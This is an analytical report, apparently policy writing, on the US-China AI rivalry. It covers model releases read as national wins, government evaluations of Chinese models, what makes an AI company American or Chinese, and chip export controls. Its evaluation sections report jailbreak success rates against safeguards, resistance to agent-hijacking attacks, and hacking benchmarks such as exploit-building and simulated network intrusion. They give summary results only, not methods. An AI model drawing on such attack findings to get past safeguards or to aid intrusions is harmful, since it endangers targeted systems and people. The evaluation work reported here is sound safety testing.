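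A stated view is more likely to be sincere if the person held it before profiting from it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of compute as a strategic chokepoint to AI safety researchers, and mentions a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark. The idea therefore predates Anthropic, which Clark co-founded three years later. This is weak evidence of sincerity, because Clark already worked at OpenAI, and someone can think compute matters without wanting to keep it from China.

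Leopold Aschenbrenner is a similar case. After leaving OpenAI, he wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake, and soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. He may have started the fund because he believed his own forecast, but someone planning such a fund also has a financial reason to publish such a forecast.

AI companies may describe their rivalry as a national contest to win government funding. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, retells a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", while he was seeking billions in government funding. The officials found no evidence of the project, and one concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch. However, he may have believed a rumour.

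Whether selling chips to China strengthens or weakens the United States depends on what Chinese buyers do with the chips and what they would use without them, not on the motives of the people arguing about it.

### Does the national framing rule out regulation?

Abiri argues that equating AI leadership with national security gives opponents of regulation a "nearly irresistible" argument. Officials normally weigh a rule's benefits against its costs. If a safety test delays a model by two months, they ask whether the harm it prevents outweighs the loss of two months' use. But if the country's survival depends on staying ahead, each month becomes so valuable that hardly any test is worth the delay. Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that governments weigh costs and benefits for medicines, cars and coal plants, but that the idea of a race exempts AI from this analysis.

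The argument also works between governments, since no government wants a limit that might bind it more than its rival. Abiri cites the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, in which the only binding commitment he finds is to meet again. He calls the result "mutually assured deregulation", because each country drops its safeguards out of fear of the other and both become less safe.

He argues that giving up regulation for speed makes sense only under three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead lasts, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

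His evidence on the second point is weaker than he suggests. British financial firms that tested products in a scheme run by their regulator got approval 40% faster than usual. The median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both comparisons are between one form of regulation and another, so they show that good rules cause less delay than bad ones, but not that they cause less delay than no rules. He also writes that most leading Chinese models cleared their government review within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with ERNIE Bot's six-month wait.

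People who favour racing reject his other two conclusions. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want. Others think a short lead could be enough, and Abiri concedes that sacrificing safety could be rational if a year's superiority were decisive. Some leads also last much longer. Arbel and Tokson accept that a few countries have led for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, which they attribute to capital and manufacturing know-how. Frontier models need those chips, so part of the American lead may be similarly durable.

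"Nearly irresistible" also overstates the argument's effect on legislators. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom that regulation would have hobbled California's aerospace industry during the Space Race, and that "US-led democratic AI" had to prevail. A month later Newsom signed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law is much milder than SB 1047 and does not require outside audits. The national argument, along with the industry's many other objections, may have helped to weaken the law but did not stop it.

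## When one company's model release is read as a national win or loss

When a company releases a strong new model, people often announce that a country has pulled ahead or fallen behind. Testers publish scores, investors and newspapers react, officials draw a conclusion about the country, and policy may change. With DeepSeek's R1, most of this took about a week.

### DeepSeek's R1, January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download its weights. According to Lawfare, R1 matched or came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming. By 26 January DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in Apple's App Store, just ahead of ChatGPT. That day, Fortune (2025) reported, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", referring to the Soviet satellite that set off the space race in 1957.

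On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost $589 billion of market value, which The Edge Singapore describes as the largest one-day loss in American stock-market history, more than double the previous record of about $279 billion. BBC's *China's DeepSeek AI shakes industry and dents America's swagger* attributes the sell-off largely to DeepSeek's claim that it had built its model for $5.6 million. Investors were guessing that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed so little computing. The sell-off did not change how many chips or engineers the United States had.

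Their guess also relied on a misleading number. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* explains that $5.6 million was the cost of the final training run for V3, an earlier DeepSeek model. That figure left out staff, hardware and preliminary experiments, which the much larger American figures probably include. Better algorithms alone typically halve training costs every eight months, so a final run for a model at GPT-4's level should have cost only about $3 million by then. R1's price, roughly 4% of o1's, was more notable.

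Officials quickly drew conclusions from DeepSeek's rise. Trump called it "a wake-up call for our industries", though he also welcomed cheaper AI. David Sacks said it proved Trump right to scrap Biden's safety order, since China had imposed nothing similar. But China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies, as Meyer (2025) points out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*. Trump also revoked the order on the day R1 came out, as Transformer notes, so R1 can only have been a justification after the fact.

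Others also used R1 to support what they already wanted. The head of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said the top concern now had to be making sure America wins, according to eNCA's *Trump warns of 'wake-up call' as low-cost Chinese AI jolts Silicon Valley*. Some concluded from R1 that export controls were futile, while the Just Security article used it to argue for stronger ones.

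Chinese policymakers and defence analysts also saw R1 as a national gain that strengthened China's strategic autonomy and changed the balance of power in AI (Defense One, 2025). Research by the firm Graphika, cited by The Soufan Center (2025), found that social media accounts linked to the Chinese state had been praising DeepSeek's models before American shares fell. This suggests that the state wanted credit for the model, but not that it had directed the work.

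Three Chinese labs besides DeepSeek announced models just before the Lunar New Year, and CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* says the Chinese government probably orchestrated the releases. Ordinary rivalry could also explain the timing, since Chinese labs try to get ahead of one another's launches.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, July to November 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described Moonshot as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. By 20 July the comparison was between countries, with *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reporting analysts' view that K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". But shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, two of Moonshot's Chinese rivals, had just plunged, so even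 if K3 was a win for China, it was not one for their shareholders.

On 23 July the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published results from a test of the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reported the next day, in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, that K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to declare American dominance in AI.

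Both reports could be right if K3 is close to the American models in general ability but far behind them in hacking. But someone who read only the headlines would have concluded on Monday that China had caught up and on Friday that it was well behind. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) complains that the idea of China certainly catching up spreads widely because it is a simple story.

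Washington's response was limited. It debated a ban that summer and decided against one, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and its brief remark does not make clear how much K3 had to do with the debate.

The Chinese labs then had two quiet months, releasing mostly small, fast models while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google brought out new flagships. American security agencies accused Chinese labs of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) describes people asking whether the country's models were finished. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and it ranked fourth in the world on the Intelligence Index, compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. 佘 took this as a sign that "China is back".

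Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro was a further-trained version of K3 and had about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. China's standing had thus risen, fallen and risen again in a little over three months, largely because of one company's release dates, although a country's supply of chips and engineers does not change that fast.

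### An American success claimed for the country

Lutnick had made a similar claim in September 2025, when CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. OpenAI had released the strongest of these, GPT-5, the month before. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and said his department would ensure continued American leadership.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every test, but scores that CAISI published that December show that the American lead would have looked a good deal smaller without OpenAI's GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, GPT-5 scored 73.5%, Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 46.9% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40.0%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5 scored 91.9%, DeepSeek scored 77.6% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%.

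### What a release can and cannot show

R1 was good evidence that DeepSeek's engineers could reach the level of o1 within a few months. What it implied about China depended on the chips they used. DeepSeek said it had used Nvidia's H800, a less powerful chip, but some people suspected that it had many of Nvidia's best chips. The BBC cites a WIRED report that the hedge fund of DeepSeek's founder had been stockpiling AI chips for years.

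If DeepSeek needed only the weaker chips, Chinese engineers can partly make up for worse hardware. If it used smuggled chips, the export controls are being evaded. If it relied on chips bought before the controls, R1 is weak evidence on both points, and DeepSeek's advantage from those chips will shrink as they age. R1 was also an early test of the controls. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that they had cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% so far and might need another year or two to have their full effect.

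One model is poor evidence of how much compute a country has. A cheap training run uses a small part of the country's supply, and the rest determines how many other models its labs can train and how many people can use them. According to an article in Just Security, DeepSeek could have trained a stronger model and served more users if it had had more chips.

One model also can't show how many strong labs a country has. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI saw growing depth in China's AI sector because more companies were joining the country's leading developers. But K2 Thinking itself was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

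K2 Thinking also shows that a high score does not guarantee adoption. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but in its first month it got only 10% as many downloads as R1 had, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

A public release reveals little about military use, which depends on what armed forces do with AI. Moonshot's K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network, but Moonshot published the model's weights, so other governments, including the American one, can use that ability too.

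### How American evaluators tested Chinese models

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. For the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the model's weights and ran it on their own servers. They combined the results of many tests using item response theory, a statistical method that uses the pattern of successes and failures to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so where the weaker model succeeds half the time, the stronger one succeeds about 91% of the time.

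The DeepSeek V4 Pro result in this table comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and the others come from CAISI's own publications.

| Chinese model | Evaluation | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Best Chinese model yet, but behind the leading American ones |
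| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 (hacking only) | July 2026 | Well behind the best American models, ahead of GLM-5.2 |

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a two-part test of K3. One part, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on 20 flaws on average.

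The second part was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the testers had built in a route for the attack.

The evaluations also covered security and censorship. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English.

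CAISI's measurements deserve more trust than Lutnick's summary of them. CAISI's role includes advancing American leadership in AI, which is a reason to read its findings carefully, but it has also published results that favoured Chinese developers. For example, it found that GLM-5.2 was unusually resistant for an open-weight model to attacks that hijack AI agents. It also worked with a British agency on K3.

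### Why scores are hard to compare

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a software test that CAISI created and kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. It scored 41.7%, and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were nearly level on competition mathematics, at 98.6% and 100%, because the test had become too easy to separate them.

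A private test is usually better evidence than a public one, because developers cannot train on its questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months on public ones.

Small choices about how to run a test also affect the scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt supplied by Z.ai. Its score on ExploitBench was 21.4% in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint assessment of K3 two weeks later. CAISI also turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers might get less help with hacking than the scores suggest.

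China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A low score on a hacking test would then partly reflect Moonshot's caution, so it would be a mistake to read it as a sign of Chinese weakness.

Distillation makes it harder to tell whose work a score reflects. If a Chinese lab trains on an American model's answers, some of the resulting ability comes from the American lab's work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak results in hacking.

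佘 sees K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, since Moonshot improved its model after American labs had strengthened their defences against distillation. Moonshot also credits K3's progress to its own design changes. But Moonshot could have collected outputs from American models before the labs strengthened their defences, so the timing does not rule out distillation.

### Measures that describe a country

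There is no agreed way to measure which country is ahead. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* describes a contest with "no clear prize or finish line" and notes that people cannot even say with confidence which of two models is smarter. Still, some facts are much more informative than others about a country's position.

| Fact about a company | Measure that would describe the country |
| --- | --- |
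| Its best model's score | How many independent labs are within a few months of the frontier |
| The cost of one training run | Total compute, and the supply of new chips and electricity |
| App downloads in one week | The share of businesses and public services that use AI regularly, and what they gain |
| Its fall or rise in market value | Investment across the whole industry |
| A score on a hacking test | What the armed forces and intelligence agencies have in use, and how good the country's defences are |

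These measures can give different results. In early 2025, the best American and Chinese models were nearly level in users' votes, but the United States had far more compute. How much each measure matters also depends on what a government wants. Beijing appears to care more about spreading AI through the economy than about AGI, so whether factories use a good model would matter more to it than who made the best one. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute.

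### The gap in December 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index from Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

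The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Customers could use K3.1 Pro from 23 October, so Moonshot as a company was 52 days behind. By the same method, K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and R1, the model that caused Nvidia's record loss, was 130 days behind.

Other measures show a wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, up from its earlier estimate of three months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a gap of six to seven months in hacking. All these figures compare public models, but a lab may have reached the same level earlier with a model it kept private.

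The open-weight gap also differs from the gap between the United States and China, because Alibaba has kept some of its models closed and some American companies publish weights. The best American open-weight model on Raschka's list, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the proprietary frontier, about three months further back than K3.1 Pro. China therefore leads among open-weight models, while the United States leads among all public models.

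## What makes an AI company American or Chinese

Counting strong AI models by country requires assigning each company to a country. This is easy for DeepSeek, whose founder, staff and offices are in China. It is harder for Manus, a startup that makes AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). Manus had Chinese founders, a head office in Singapore and, for several months, an American owner. The country people assign it to depends on which of these facts they think matter.

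### An older argument about ownership

Americans argued about the same problem around 1990, when Japanese companies were building cars in the United States and American companies were moving factories abroad. In the article "Who Is Us?", Robert Reich, later President Clinton's labour secretary, compared two imaginary companies. One has American owners and an American head office but does most of its research, manufacturing and hiring abroad. The other has foreign owners but does most of that work in the United States. Reich thought the foreign-owned company mattered more to America's economic future. He later argued in The American Prospect (1991) that the country should worry less about corporate nationality and more about whether its workers were gaining the skills they needed.

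The economist Laura Tyson answered Reich in the same magazine with *They Are Not Us* (1991). She thought he had asked the right question, but that hardly any real companies looked like his examples. In 1988, American multinationals still had 78% of their assets and 74% of their employees at home, higher shares than in 1977. American companies spent only 8.6% of their research budgets abroad. Ownership was therefore a good guide to where the best jobs were.

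So Tyson's economic case for ownership depends on where the owners put the work, which Reich also cared about. She accepted that Reich might be right about the next century. Fourteen years later, the magazine asked them who had been right, and Reich said that events had moved faster than he predicted. By then, 48% of American imports came from American companies' own operations abroad.

Her argument about defence does not depend on those figures. A foreign-owned company might not be able to replace an American one in a conflict, even if its American factories looked identical. But she thought control of production sometimes mattered more than ownership, and that the main danger was depending on a few foreign suppliers. A government could require foreign companies to keep their research and factories within its borders.

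### Applying the tests

From Britain's perspective, Google DeepMind resembles Reich's foreign-owned company. Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014 and later merged it with its own AI researchers in California. Many of the skilled jobs are in Britain, but an American company owns the models. The table compares Google DeepMind with Anthropic and with Manus just after Meta bought it.

| Test | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Manus, January 2026 |
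| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incorporation | Delaware | Britain, within an American group | Singapore |
| Head office | San Francisco | London | Singapore, previously Beijing |
| Control of votes | Founders and a trust | Google's parent, Alphabet | Meta |
| Shares | Amazon, Google and many investors, including Gulf funds | Alphabet | Meta |
| Skilled staff | Americans and foreign nationals | Mainly in London and California | Chinese founders, with a team in Singapore |
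| Customers | Worldwide, but not Chinese-controlled companies | Google's users worldwide | Outside China |
| Government able to give binding orders | American | American through the owner, British through the London office | Chinese, as it turned out |

A company can change its place of incorporation or head office in a few months, so these are the easiest tests of nationality to manipulate. Voting control is harder to change. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to list its shares, describes one special share that gives a company belonging to its seven founders 50.1% of ordinary shareholder votes. A trust, whose members have no financial stake, can choose most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

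Ownership can be a poor guide to control. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes the two companies are expected to hold in Anthropic after its listing. Together they would own 28.4% of the shares but generally have no votes.

### Gulf money in American labs

Investors from the Gulf states own parts of several American labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has the widest reach, with stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, then changed its mind.

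The stakes whose size is known are small. The Saudi company HUMAIN invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX, and ended up with about 0.24% of the combined company, according to The Circuit's *Saudi Arabia's Humain took $3 billion stake in xAI*. The Circuit's *Gulf wealth funds poised to profit from Anthropic, SpaceX IPOs* reports that the Saudi billionaire Prince Alwaleed's company and private office together hold 0.63% of SpaceX. The Qatari and Omani state funds also invested in xAI, according to Hancock (2026), *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*.

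Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors together bought about 7% of the company, which is a rough upper limit on MGX's latest purchase. GIC (2026), a Singaporean state fund that helped lead the round, lists MGX as one of 18 other significant investors. MGX had also co-led a round that February, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), so its total holding is larger than what it bought in May.

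Stakes of this size would not give the Gulf states control of Anthropic, where the founders and the trust could outvote them. But a shareholder may have influence in other ways, because labs need to raise money repeatedly and the Gulf also offers land and electricity for data centres. G42, the Emirati company that launched MGX with a state fund, is an investor in OpenAI through MGX and is also building a campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other American companies. Hancock puts the campus's planned capacity at up to 5 gigawatts, of which 1 gigawatt is for a project called Stargate UAE.

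A data centre abroad also gives the host government leverage over the company. The host could cut off the electricity or seize the machines, along with any model weights stored on them. But OpenAI's staff and data centres elsewhere would be out of its reach.

### How Manus became Chinese again

Butterfly Effect, the company behind the AI agent Manus, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025 and moved to Singapore that summer, laying off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* reports that the company also dropped a planned partnership with Alibaba's AI business.

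*China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests that American rules may have encouraged Manus's move to Singapore. The United States largely bars investment in China's AI sector, and the Treasury was reportedly examining a Manus funding round that included the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark. A Singaporean company could also have obtained Nvidia's advanced chips more easily.

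In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus for a reported $2 billion. Meta promised that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus" and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). After that, Manus had neither a Chinese owner nor a head office in China.

Beijing still treated Manus as Chinese. Caixin's *China to Review Meta's Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026) reports that on 8 January 2026 the commerce ministry announced a review of the deal under China's rules on technology exports and outbound investment. Officials noted that the startup still relied on Chinese talent and technology. Their reasoning is close to Reich's view that skilled work matters more than ownership, although Reich wanted governments to train workers and Beijing wanted to keep technology from leaving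 the country.

In March the authorities called the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026), which cites Reuters. Staff in Singapore kept working. On 27 April China's main economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal. By then Manus's employees had joined Meta's AI team, and its former investors had received their money.

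Manus then considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August some of its former investors bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion. Benchmark, the largest shareholder before Meta, did not take part. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reports that Tencent took over Benchmark's stake and became the largest shareholder. By September Manus was operating independently under its founders again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

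Before the sale, the largest shareholder of this supposedly Chinese startup was American. Its ownership became Chinese-led only because Beijing objected to an American buyer. Chinese officials could not enforce their order at Meta's Singapore office, but they could hold the founders and put pressure on Chinese investors such as Tencent. Meta may also have been readier to comply because it sells advertising to Chinese companies.

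Other companies have had little success leaving their nationality behind. Gordon notes that TikTok's international headquarters in Singapore did not prevent an American ban, and that the fashion company Shein, which also became Singaporean, had still not managed to list its shares.

### Rules that give a company a nationality

The Manus case left Chinese founders with a hard choice. If they stay in China, they lose access to American money and the best chips, but if they leave, Beijing may stop them from selling the company. Gordon expects some to start their companies abroad.

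The Chinese government is also scrutinizing AI companies that stay in China more closely. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that in April 2026 the planning agency said it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies, particularly American investment, much more closely. According to a Bloomberg report that Gordon cites, officials were considering requiring AI companies to get approval before raising American money, and had warned Moonshot AI and ByteDance.

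American law also lets the president block a foreign takeover of an American company if the takeover threatens national security, under a provision that Tyson discussed in 1991. For staff, the restrictions depend on the person's nationality rather than the employer's. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's newest models applied even to the company's own foreign staff.

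This gives Washington leverage over any lab that recruits from abroad. Anthropic warns in its listing documents that immigration limits could restrict its technical hiring, and that its public positions on AI policy could lead to visa measures against employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) notes that the company does not say how many employees are at risk.

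An AI company can also set its own test for a customer's nationality. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies controlled by owners from countries where it does not sell, such as China, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says this includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those countries. Anthropic had found Chinese companies using its models through subsidiaries abroad. The Decoder lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the ban could affect. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) calls it the first such limit by an American AI company.

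Anthropic excludes Chinese-owned companies because Chinese law can force companies to share data or work with the intelligence services. Ownership is a sensible way to identify companies that face this pressure, and Anthropic can check it more easily than the loyalties or locations of a customer's staff. But an ownership test misses some cases. Manus would have passed one in January 2026 because Meta had bought it, yet two months later its founders were under the control of the Chinese authorities. The test can also exclude a European subsidiary whose staff and computers are all outside China, if a Chinese parent owns most of it. Anthropic still has a reason to exclude that subsidiary, since the parent could pass on what the subsidiary learned.

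### Which test answers which question

For jobs, the location of the work matters most, as Reich argued. A researcher at Google DeepMind in London earns a salary and trains colleagues in Britain, even though the profits belong to an American company. Ownership matters if the owner might later move the work home.

**Tax** depends on where a company reports its profits and pays its staff. Owners matter too, because dividends and gains on shares may go abroad. Reich had predicted that large companies would depend less on American workers. He later said he had failed to see that these companies would use their political power to cut taxes, leaving less for public investment. A company with an American head office could therefore contribute less to the American budget than its size suggests.

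In a war, the government that can reach the staff, model weights and data centres is in the strongest position. Voting control and place of incorporation help mainly because a government can use them to identify whom to order. More than one government may have this power. For instance, Washington could order Google to withhold DeepMind's models from Britain, while London could try to stop staff or equipment from leaving.

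Staff may also refuse to help their own government, which may need engineers' cooperation even when it has legal power over their company. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, recalls that in 2018 Google employees pressed the company to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon programme.

The risk of **leakage** depends on who has seen the technology and where copies of it are. A foreign shareholder with a 1% stake and no access to the research is probably a smaller risk than an engineer who knows how to train the next model and takes a job at a rival. Competitors can also study a model sold to the public, such as OpenAI's o1, without any tie to its maker.

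## Chip sales to China and US export controls

Nvidia is a Delaware company based in California, and the American government can give it binding orders. It would earn more if Chinese AI labs could buy its best chips, which Washington has tried to prevent since 2022. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that the AI race "is not simply about market share". He asked whether the country could trust "supposedly American companies" with its most sensitive technology, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of boosting profits for years by putting national security at risk.

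A leading AI company's interest and its government's stated goal conflict more openly here than anywhere else. But the government has not pursued its goal consistently, and Warren complained partly that the government let Huang do this.

### The rules since 2022

| Date | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Washington restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China |
| November 2023 | It starts to require a licence for Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate |
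| April 2025 | It restricts the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market |
| July–August 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume, in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, for a 25% fee |
| January 2026 | A new rule sets the conditions for H200 sales |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts renting chips to Chinese companies from data centres abroad |
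| December 2026 | Congress prepares to ban sales of newer chips in its annual defence bill |

The January rule moved H200 applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Exporters had to certify that enough chips remained for American buyers. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* describes the government's fee on the sales as a 25% tariff and reports that a volume cap limited China to half as many H200s as American customers bought. The rule's text in the Federal Register also required exporters to list any remote users in China. The fee gave the government a share of the money but did not restrict how Chinese labs could use the chips.

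Beijing also held sales back. In the summer of 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. According to press reports in January 2026, Chinese customs at first blocked the H200, but the government later approved some purchases. Chinese labs wanted more American chips than their government wanted them to have, so companies and the state were in conflict in China too.

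On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive in Jensen Huang's absence, said the company would ship no more licensed H200-generation chips to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Huang returned with Trump's backing after 11 days out of the job over misconduct, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026).

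### Renting chips from data centres abroad

Chinese labs can train models on chips they don't own by renting time on chips in Malaysia or Singapore over the internet. Until recently, American controls mainly covered shipments. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, confirmed that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence to receive advanced chips. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the Trump administration had left some doubt about this by dropping a broader Biden-era rule. But Chinese companies could still rent chips.

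A US rule of 19 November 2026 targets remote access to GPUs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 H200s would reach it, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that frontier labs use.

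The rule also covers data centres that start serving Chinese customers after receiving their chips. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), provides for case-by-case review, so it is not a complete ban. It also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Officials will therefore need to know both who a customer is and what it is running.

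The threshold applies to a single data centre or several that work together as one, so a Chinese lab could perhaps rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would be enough for many small experiments or for serving customers, but poor for training one very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

The nationality test is based on the location of a company's headquarters or ultimate parent, so it would not have covered Manus while Meta owned the company. Anthropic's ownership test would not have covered Manus then either.

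The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies whose ultimate parent is American if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. The government adopted the exemption to prevent diversion to China, but it also helps American companies compete.

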